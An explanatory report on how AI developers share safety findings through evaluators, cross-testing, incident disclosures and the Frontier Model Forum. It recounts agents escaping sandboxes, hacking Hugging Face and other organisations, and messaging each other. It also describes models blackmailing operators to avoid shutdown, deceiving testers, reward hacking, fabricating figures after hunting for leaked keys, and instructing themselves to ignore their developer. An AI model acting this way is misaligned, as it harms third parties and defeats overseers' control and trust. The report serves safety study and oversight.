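| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish |

Apollo's is the most detailed public assessment. Six people will spend four months inside OpenAI examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not bring out this behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Another company could use these claims as a checklist without seeing OpenAI's data.

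The evidence may be harder to pass on. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

The blogger thezvi, who quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones is harsher in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), objecting that the company being examined has the final say on much of what the evaluators see. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself doesn't claim to offer unlimited access in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and concedes in a footnote that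 METR's assessment is less extensive than METR proposed. Even so, four months inside OpenAI is much longer than the six days on site that outside investigators got after the Hugging Face incident in July.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to the pledge, but its choice of Accenture raises a different problem, because the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator needs to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company it evaluates. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

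METR is the only evaluator in the table that works inside both companies, so it has the best chance of spreading testing practices between them. If it found at one company that a common test misses a certain kind of deception, it could look for the same gap at the other without revealing any secrets. It has not publicly reported doing so, and its work at OpenAI had only just begun when the company announced it. All of the arrangements are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its evaluators' questions can end the arrangement or narrow its scope next time.

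### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

Two companies can also work together without an intermediary. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's models, and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The testers sent requests through an API, the connection that customers' software uses, and had no access to the models' inner workings. According to OpenAI, both companies switched off some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

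Anthropic mostly looked for bad behaviour in long simulated conversations, using the approach it later released as Petri. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's models in most of these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and were much more willing to help with requests such as making drugs or planning attacks. Every model from both companies at least sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator to avoid being shut down. All except o3 also showed some sycophancy.

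OpenAI tested whether models follow the right instructions, resist jailbreaks, and avoid making things up or scheming. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time and so made few errors, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule, and OpenAI's were more likely to help with harmful requests.

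Each company's tests exposed weaknesses in the other's models, which is the main argument for cross-testing. A developer tends to look for the failures it already worries about. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists avoiding blind spots unique to individual companies among the benefits of cross-testing. But each company ran its own tests and handed over the results, so neither had to learn how to run the other's. A company that receives a list of its model's faults can fix them, but it can't run the same test on its next model unless it also receives the test.

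It is hard to find a change that either company made because of the exercise. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* mentions both the exercise and OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 was significantly less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but doesn't link the two. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, about a month after the testing ended, so OpenAI had probably done most of the work on it already. Anthropic turned its testing approach into a public tool, but it had been developing the tool before the exercise and might have released it anyway.

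### The agreement that may never have been signed

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a formal deal on such tests. According to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, which summarises the report, the companies and their lawyers worked on a legally binding agreement early in the year. Each would have had API access to the other's commercial models, and neither would have kept the other's data.

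The original source did not know whether the companies had concluded the agreement before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, though some later coverage described the talks as still under way. Both companies declined to comment. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies abandoned the agreement for unknown reasons, but this is weak evidence because he relied on a podcast's summary of other reporting. Neither company has announced an agreement or published any tests under one.

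Ehsan gives plausible reasons why a company might walk away from a testing agreement. A tester can collect a rival's answers and use them to train a cheaper imitation, which the promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent. A documented warning from a rival would also help anyone who later sued over a harmful release, so the first company to accept outside testing takes on a legal risk that others avoid. Fear of antitrust law may also discourage such agreements.

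Even if both companies had signed it, the draft agreement would not have covered unreleased models, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*. Elon Musk went further at a conference that September, calling for rival developers to test each other's models before release.

### Why the same test can give different answers

Suppose two developers run the same test on the same model, which has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task each time it tries. One developer gives the model a single attempt at each task and reports a success rate of 10%. The other gives it ten independent attempts, counts the task as solved if any of them works, and reports 65%. A company that requires extra safeguards at a 50% success rate would add them under the second method but not the first.

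Some models also score differently when they can write out their reasoning first or use better tools. OpenAI left reasoning on for most of its tests of Claude and reported the results separately when it turned reasoning off. It also warned that it was not aiming for exact comparisons, because each company knows its own models better and has different access to them. A developer can spend months learning how to get the best results from its own model, while a rival testing that model may have only a few weeks.

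A single tester can reduce this problem by running the same tests on every developer's models. The security company Gray Swan does this for reward hacking, in which a model exploits gaps in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reward hacked 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. All developers have known about reward hacking for years, so whatever OpenAI and Anthropic do to control it has either not reached the others or not worked for them.

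A good score is less informative if a model has practised for the test. Public tasks can end up in training data by accident, and a developer can also deliberately train a model on similar scenarios. Suppose a sound model passes a new test 95% of the time and a dangerously deceptive one passes 20% of the time. An observer who initially considers the two equally likely should be about 83% confident that a model is sound after it passes. If training on similar scenarios raises the deceptive model's pass rate to 90%, a pass should leave the observer only about 51% confident.

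Keeping some tasks secret is the usual way to stop models from learning a test's answers, but it makes the test harder to share. An evaluator can instead hold the tasks and run them on each company's model, as long as the companies don't keep the conversations and train on them. Petri's auditor can also invent new details for each conversation, which makes the right answers harder to memorise, though a model could still learn to recognise the style of the test.

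### Catching another company's fault before release

The 2025 exercise couldn't have caught a fault before release, because customers were already using all six models. The nearest public example of one frontier developer's test finding a problem in another's unreleased model is xAI's use of a sycophancy test that Anthropic researchers had published in 2023. The test checks whether a model goes along with a wrong answer that a user suggests when asking a question. xAI reported a sycophancy rate of 7% for Grok 4. In November 2025, it reported 19% or 23% for Grok 4.1, depending on whether the model reasoned first. xAI released Grok 4.1 even though the test had shown a clear increase in sycophancy.

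A stronger case involves Apollo, an outside evaluator. In 2024 it tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal the developer doesn't share. The following spring it ran similar tests on an early version of Claude Opus 4. That version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, even for internal use. Anthropic published this advice in the system card and said it had largely fixed the problems before release. It had also seen similar behaviour in its own tests, so it might have fixed the problems without Apollo.

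There is no public record of one frontier developer's test finding a serious fault in another's model and leading that company to fix it before release. This may have happened privately, since companies rarely publish the faults they fix before release. But rivals have had few chances to find such faults, because they almost never see each other's unreleased models.

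## Whether the lessons of the 2026 AI agent incidents crossed company lines

Competing AI developers rarely see each other's unreleased models, but in 2026 they learned a good deal about each other's accidents. At OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, AI agents being tested got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that carries out a task of many steps on its own, using software tools such as a web browser.

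The 2026 incidents come close to a natural experiment on whether AI companies learn from each other. Four rivals had similar failures, and each could read what the others disclosed. If they do learn from each other, one company's disclosure should lead the others to search their own records, fix the same weakness and have fewer such failures afterwards.

### What went wrong in the tests

Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer where a model can act without affecting anything outside. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had left out the safeguards used in its released products so that it could see the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they shared an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the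 road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got online through flaws in the service and used it to leave each other messages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for answers to the test.

The test was part of the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up. Most already had the answer they needed, but many kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly expected the grading program to check how they had found it.

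OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have stopped the break-in. It monitored models' written reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software around the model in ChatGPT can make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely in this test. These practices had not spread from one part of OpenAI to another, though sharing them within a company should be much easier than sharing them with a rival.

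Warnings also spread poorly within OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and getting online. On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed the software service, but the managers who handled the crash did not know about the message board or what it meant. Staff repaired the service, and the tests resumed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

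Anthropic's failure was simpler. The company was using test environments from Irregular, an outside company that helps developers run security tests. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude mostly took the real systems it found for part of the exercise, and it gained access to three organisations. In the most serious case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. These models also ran without their usual safeguards, and nobody was checking the logs closely enough to notice.

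Three Claude models were involved. The oldest, Opus 4.7, continued its attack even after it identified the target as real in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 considered early on that the target might be real, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it had evidence that the target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated cases.

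Checking every connection before the tests began would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents. It would have helped OpenAI less, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and did not know about the flaws its agents found. A rival that copied one company's fix could therefore still be vulnerable to the other company's failure.

### How long discovery and disclosure took

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed dates for their main incidents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, lists the breach of an Australian government website among OpenAI's other incidents. Maundrill (2026), in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, reports that a Meta model exploited a third party's security flaw during an evaluation. Geller (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, reports that Google's models got into three companies. A dash in the table marks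 a missing entry.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public knew | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | June | – | – | By 24 September | Paused training of its most capable models in September, after several disclosures |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Break-in from 11 July | Alert on 19 July, link made on 20 July | By 21 July | 21 July | Paused some training, isolated tests better, made monitoring compulsory |
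| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Stopped its hacking tests, paused some training, planned closer checks on contractors |
| Meta | – | – | – | By 6 August | – |
| Google, three companies | – | – | – | By 21 September | – |

For the two cases with full dates, the delays were:

| Interval | OpenAI, Hugging Face | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First break-in to discovery | 8 days | 85 to 114 days |
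| Discovery to telling those affected | 1 to 2 days | 3 days |
| Discovery to telling the public | 2 days | 6 days |
| First break-in to telling the public | 10 days | 91 to 120 days |

Anthropic gives only the month of its earliest case, which is why the figures are ranges. When it published, it had not yet managed to reach one of the three organisations. The Medicare breach took between 86 and 115 days to become public.

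Most of Anthropic's delay came before it discovered the incidents. The six days between discovery and announcement were at most 7% of the total, whereas reading the test logs sooner could have saved months. If Anthropic had found and published its first case promptly in April, OpenAI would have had about two months' warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI's figures look better partly because they start from the break-in. Counting from 26 May, when an agent first got online, OpenAI took 55 days to understand what was happening. Hugging Face had also noticed the attack by itself, and told the public on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced its involvement. By the time of OpenAI's alert, the agents had moved on to OpenAI's own network and spent six days attacking it.

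Accounts differ on how OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, OpenAI claims it became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its own account, OpenAI credits an internal alert. Both could be partly right. According to Willison's reconstruction from a talk by OpenAI, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the company finished its internal investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. It learned that they had already been revoked, and realised that its own agents were behind the attack.

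### The search that one disclosure prompted

Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted its review. It began searching its records on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day, when it saw signs of a problem. It had identified all three incidents by 24 July, before any of the victims had complained. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions, so without the search the incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

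This is good evidence that a lesson crossed company lines, and it didn't take much information. When OpenAI (2026) first announced the incident, it gave only an outline and called its findings preliminary. Its full report came 36 days later. The outline was enough for Anthropic to start looking, because it only needed to know that a supposedly sealed test could leak. An early notice can therefore be more useful to rivals than a thorough report, at least when they can check their own records for the same problem.

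Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, found six in which Claude had got into real systems, and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. Meta's incident became public a week after Anthropic's, and Google's followed in September. Both companies may have been responding to the earlier disclosures, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

The companies may also have shared a contractor. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Irregular was the vendor in incidents at all three companies, and Anthropic's report confirms Irregular's role in its case. The Hugging Face attack was different because OpenAI ran that test on its own infrastructure. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) notes that OpenAI later described incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute as separate. A shared contractor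 can therefore explain some of the resemblance between the companies' failures, but it doesn't explain the Hugging Face attack, which was the most serious.

A faulty test environment that several developers use can cause several incidents at once. Those incidents are weaker evidence of carelessness across the industry than the same number of unrelated failures. A shared contractor can also repair the environment for every customer and warn them all on the same day. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, ten days before news of Meta's incident, and Irregular began its own investigation. If Irregular then checked its work for other customers, they benefited from Anthropic's search without doing their own.

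### Whether it happened again

To judge whether the companies learned from each other's incidents, we need to know when each incident happened, not when it was reported. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) dates the escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to between July and August, but Anthropic's began in April. Anthropic could not have prevented them by learning from OpenAI's announcement in late July. The escapes show that the three companies shared a weakness, but only later incidents can show whether anyone fixed it.

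On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI described its stronger controls, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, citing the state's complaint, reports that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, so it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

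In August, OpenAI said that staff should pause an activity after a severe alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If the September alert counted as severe, the response took about four times as long as the rule allowed.

Even so, this incident went better than the one in July. OpenAI noticed in minutes instead of eight days, and the agent reached a chatbot instead of breaking into another company. Monitoring had improved a lot, but the agent still got out of the sandbox and people were slow to stop the run. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and told Mills it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

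Other disclosures that month were about older events. On 16 September, OpenAI published six new cases of misbehaviour by its models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the earliest was from the previous October. In one case, a model that could not find the financial data it needed looked for other people's leaked access keys and then made the figures up. In another, agents uploaded a file to public websites so that other agents could get it, although they had been told to use only local files. An unreleased model also added instructions to its own notes to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 sets of notes like this.

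The October case took almost a year to become public, so at least some of the six reflect better reporting rather than new failures. OpenAI also introduced publication deadlines, which help only with incidents that someone has noticed. It aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases involving other organisations can take longer.

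In September, Anthropic also disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters. The incident is evidence against Anthropic's fixes only if it happened after them. If it happened earlier, it suggests that the July search, which turned up three incidents in a day, was incomplete.

New cases continued into the autumn. In October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task to see what they would do. The agents had to obtain official answers to maths problems that did not exist, supposedly from a test owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to AndreyEx's Russian account, *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, the instructions repeatedly told the agents never to stop.

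On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for confidential information. Over three hours they sent 487 messages to Epoch AI's staff and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up. Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents reached the real one again.

Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch AI could not confirm this. Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI had published its finding that agents take bigger risks when they can't solve a task and can't safely give up. Trajectory Labs was studying this behaviour but still let its agents reach the internet. The lesson about containment has to reach everyone who runs capable agents, including outside researchers.

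Some of the later reports are weaker evidence. The AI company Cohere said in October that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Cohere competes with Alibaba, and an attempt inside a sandbox is more like a near miss than a break-in.

Other reports involved agents in everyday use. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes how two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to get into apps on the accounts of NewCore, a security company. None of the attempts succeeded, but one agent kept trying after its owner had told it four times not to act by itself. The article also cites a Reuters review of more than 24 internal posts at Meta about unprompted actions by the company's Muse agent, including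 reading an employee's private messages. Meta called these isolated incidents. A better test sandbox would not have prevented any of this, because customers have to give these agents some access for them to be useful.

### More incidents, or more reports of them

The number of incidents the public hears about depends on four things that can all change at once: how many times developers run agents, how often a run goes wrong, how many of those failures they notice, and how many they disclose.

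Suppose a company runs 100,000 tests and 0.1% go wrong. If it notices 20% of the 100 failures and discloses half of those, the public hears of 10. The next year the company halves the failure rate to 0.05% but runs 300,000 tests. It notices 80% of the 150 failures and discloses all of those, so the public hears of 120. Reported incidents have gone up twelvefold, although each test is half as likely to go wrong.

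Mills's sources said that in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including failed attempts to get past safeguards and some tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The total was probably high partly because developers do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. A 2% rate of misbehaviour over 500,000 runs would produce 10,000 incidents.

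The gap between what companies know and what they publish also distorts the count. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had made 27 such incidents public by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK, or about a third. Publishing the rest would roughly triple the public count even if no new failures occurred. The state's figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks, and no court has tested its claims.

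Failure rates are more useful than counts, but only when the tests are similar. The UK AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Cross. That is about 8%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 14%. In Anthropic's review, about one run in 23,500 ended in a break-in. Mills notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a test where it couldn't complete the task any other way.

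These numbers don't mean that one company's agents are thousands of times safer than another's, because they measure different things. The Institute counted any unauthorised action, Anthropic's review counted only real break-ins, and the test of Opus 5.5 was designed to tempt the model into escaping. Showing whether the July disclosures made agents safer would require running the same test, with the same effort, on several companies' models before and after the fixes. The evidence so far does not establish whether the rate of such failures fell or rose.

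### Reasons to think companies learned

Anthropic responded quickly by the standards of other industries. It was searching its records two days after a rival's announcement and had published its own failures within nine days. British Airways and Air France, by comparison, differed over a safety change to Concorde for five years. No regulator made Anthropic search, and the victims of its failures didn't know enough to complain.

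Both companies also interrupted work they valued. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models it intended to release, moved staff to safety and security, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It said these measures came at significant cost and delayed its research. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the first day of its review. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in AI training at Anthropic, along with tighter security and organisational changes. Competing developers have a strong incentive not to stop, so these pauses are better evidence than promises would be that both companies took the incidents seriously.

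Rivals can learn a lot from the published investigations. OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of their own the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI identified several causes that could apply at any company: its models cheated to get a better score, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated when they shouldn't have, and adopted goals from each other.

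OpenAI's remedies are also specific enough to copy. It now requires monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and tests where they use tools. It is rewarding models for saying that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also teaching them not to trust instructions from unauthorised agents. During the attack, one agent wrote in its reasoning that its plan was unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent told it to. Any developer whose agents work together could have this problem.

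However, OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The agents had started leaving messages on 12 May, and OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, so the investigators examined one week of nearly ten. That week included the attack on Hugging Face, but not the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June or most of the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The missed warnings may be the most useful part for other companies, which could have the same trouble passing a strange observation from one team to another, but they mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account of them.

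Some of the remaining failures may also be easy to fix. Security researchers told Mills that simple measures would prevent some of what made the Hugging Face episode look so dangerous. Some people at OpenAI think the episode was a one-off, caused by unusual tests of an unreleased model, and expect later incidents to be less severe. The September escape, which OpenAI spotted within minutes, is consistent with that view.

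### Reasons to think they did not

Four leading companies made similar mistakes within months. Geller traces Google's incidents to the same defects in test environments that had caused problems at the other three. None of the basic lessons was new. Researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems exploit flaws in their tests, and Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. If the companies had been learning well from each other and from ordinary computer security, at least some of them should have had continuous monitoring and properly sealed tests before July.

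The documented learning between companies is mostly about looking for problems rather than preventing them. Anthropic credits OpenAI with prompting its review, but its first list of fixes came from its own incidents. It published that list 27 days before OpenAI's full report, so it could not have borrowed the detailed remedies in that report. OpenAI's changes likewise came from its own investigation. Both companies now want more monitoring and better isolation, but they could have reached those conclusions separately.

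The failures also continued after everyone had been warned. OpenAI's agent escaped in September despite the new controls, and Trajectory Labs let its agents onto the internet in October. Some AI executives and safety researchers told Mills they had limited confidence that companies could prevent all such behaviour. Capable agents keep trying different approaches, and developers can't list in advance every approach they should block. If that is right, copying the fix for one incident will often fail to prevent the next, because the next agent will find a different way out.

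Older evidence supports this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites Richards and colleagues (2025), who found that few incidents in collections of AI incident reports led to a visible corrective response. Those collections cover a much wider range of AI than frontier agents, and a company can fix a problem without telling anyone, but then its rivals can't copy the fix. The response to the attack on Hugging Face was unusually public, perhaps because the company was well known and had already announced the attack. Other companies may learn very little from less dramatic incidents.

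The aftermath may also discourage openness. California drew on OpenAI's own disclosures when it sued the company, according to NPR. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling investigators, and The Vanguard USA quotes the complaint as calling the company's answers a "smattering" of public information and "self-serving blog posts". OpenAI notified dozens of organisations about intrusions by its agents, according to the state's account in Inc. Russia, and most of those cases had not been public before. Other companies could conclude that they should disclose more to avoid such accusations, or that they should record and publish as little as the law allows.

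## Organisations and laws for sharing safety information

A company that is afraid to announce a failure publicly could still tell its rivals in private, or report it to an authority that keeps the details confidential. Several American developers have had a private channel since 2025, and California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require reports. The private channel is better suited to sharing information about outside attackers than about a company's own accidents, and the authorities mostly do not pass on the reports they receive.

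### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI safety. Its members took 20 months to agree on how to do this. In March 2025, all the members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

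The agreement covers three kinds of information, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives examples of each:

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Jailbreaks and poisoned training data are examples.
- *Threats* are attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it. A company might share what it knows about a group of hackers and their methods.
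- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

Companies share voluntarily and only with other members. If Anthropic finds a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, it can pass the jailbreak to the other members in confidence, and they can try it on their own models the same day. Before the agreement, the Forum experimented with briefings on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's threat reports, and helped notify researchers at other member companies.

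In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker, and to build datasets for testing how models respond to them. Companies may learn more from the guidance than from any single jailbreak, because they can apply it to requests nobody has tried yet.

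Outsiders can't check much of this because the Forum has not published how many items its members shared, who sent them, how quickly they arrived or what the recipients changed. The Forum could have written almost the same update if one company had contributed everything. It says that the information supported its members' efforts to improve safety, but it gives no example of a safeguard that a company added because of a rival's warning. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. The Forum could still publish how many items members shared and how long they took to arrive without revealing their contents.

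### Accidents fit the agreement badly

It is unclear whether the agreement covers a developer's own accidents. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents' skill at finding software flaws was a capability of concern, so OpenAI could have shared that. The hole in its sandbox may not count as a vulnerability, because it was a flaw in the test set-up and the Forum's examples are all weaknesses in models. OpenAI's staff also failed to pass on the warning signs they saw in May, and that failure doesn't fit any of the three categories.

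Misaligned behaviour is a borderline case too. If a model deceives its testers, its developer could describe this as a flaw that compromises safety or as a sign of autonomy. But the Forum defines threats as things that people do to models, and its examples of vulnerabilities are mostly ways for people to attack models. A company could probably find a category for an accident if it wanted to share it, but could also reasonably say that the agreement doesn't cover it.

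The Forum seems to treat accidents as a separate matter. In its update, it describes incident reporting as a related route that is still emerging, and promises to help the different routes work together. OpenAI and Anthropic are both founding members, but Anthropic credits OpenAI's public announcement with prompting the search that uncovered its own break-ins, so the Forum's private channel apparently hadn't already prompted one.

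### Who is left out

The Forum's members did not include xAI or any Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, when they signed the agreement. The Forum planned in February 2026 to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Until that happens, non-members have to wait for a member to publish it.

In 2026, members also used the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models. The usual method is *distillation*, in which a developer sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A company that spots suspicious accounts can warn the others, which may be receiving the same questions.

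This shows that companies share information most readily when a problem costs all of them money, an outsider is responsible, and the victim has nothing to be embarrassed about, as with distillation. None of these conditions applies when a company's own agents break into somebody's database. The companies have shown that they can exchange sensitive information, so technical obstacles probably don't explain the lack of a similar exchange about accidents.

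Stopping distillation could still make later attempts safer by keeping copiers behind in capability for longer. But copiers wouldn't learn any of those practices from being blocked, and the developers that members suspect of copying are among the least likely to be invited into the Forum.

### Why a company might keep an accident to itself

California's use of OpenAI's published accounts in its lawsuit gives other companies a reason to disclose less, and even a confidential report to rivals might not stay confidential in court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is also investigating several AI companies. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the investigation to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. Those documents could include a frank account that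 engineers wrote for their counterparts at another company.

American law addresses a similar problem in computer security. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection from liability when they share signs of an attack or ways to defend against one. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked Congress in November to extend the law, which expires on 11 December 2026. They cited this protection as a reason companies share. The law could cover the technical traces of an attack by an AI agent, but it is much less clear that it would cover an explanation of why the developer failed to control the agent.

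Trade secrets are a second difficulty. To explain why an agent misbehaved, a company may have to describe how it trained the agent, what it rewarded and how its test environment worked. Rivals would want this information for commercial reasons. But a warning such as "check whether your software service can reach the internet" gives away very little, so companies could share many useful lessons without revealing important secrets.

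Reputation may matter more than either. A company that tells its rivals about an accident is admitting a failure to firms that compete for its customers and staff. If they disclose nothing in return, it looks like the only careless one. Each company would therefore prefer to hear about the others' accidents without describing its own, and a voluntary scheme cannot prevent this.

AI developers have some of the same common interest that led America's nuclear operators to share embarrassing information through their own institute. After July, the public and Congress worried about the whole industry, not only OpenAI. But an AI developer can also gain customers from a rival's accident.

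### Whether competition law stands in the way

American competition (antitrust) law forbids rivals to agree on prices, divide up customers or jointly limit output. Companies that break it can face government action and private lawsuits for three times the damage they caused. Lawyers may therefore advise against any unusual contact with a competitor, even about safety.

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to disagree about how seriously antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared the work to cooperation between airlines. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a narrow waiver so that developers can coordinate safety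 measures without risking accusations of collusion. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate sharing information from slowing down together. A law-firm analysis, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, treats sharing model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques as less risky under antitrust law. This information resembles technical information about cyberattacks, and the FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that sharing that was unlikely to break the law. Talks about release dates, spending on training or the pace of development are much riskier, because they concern what each company will produce and when.

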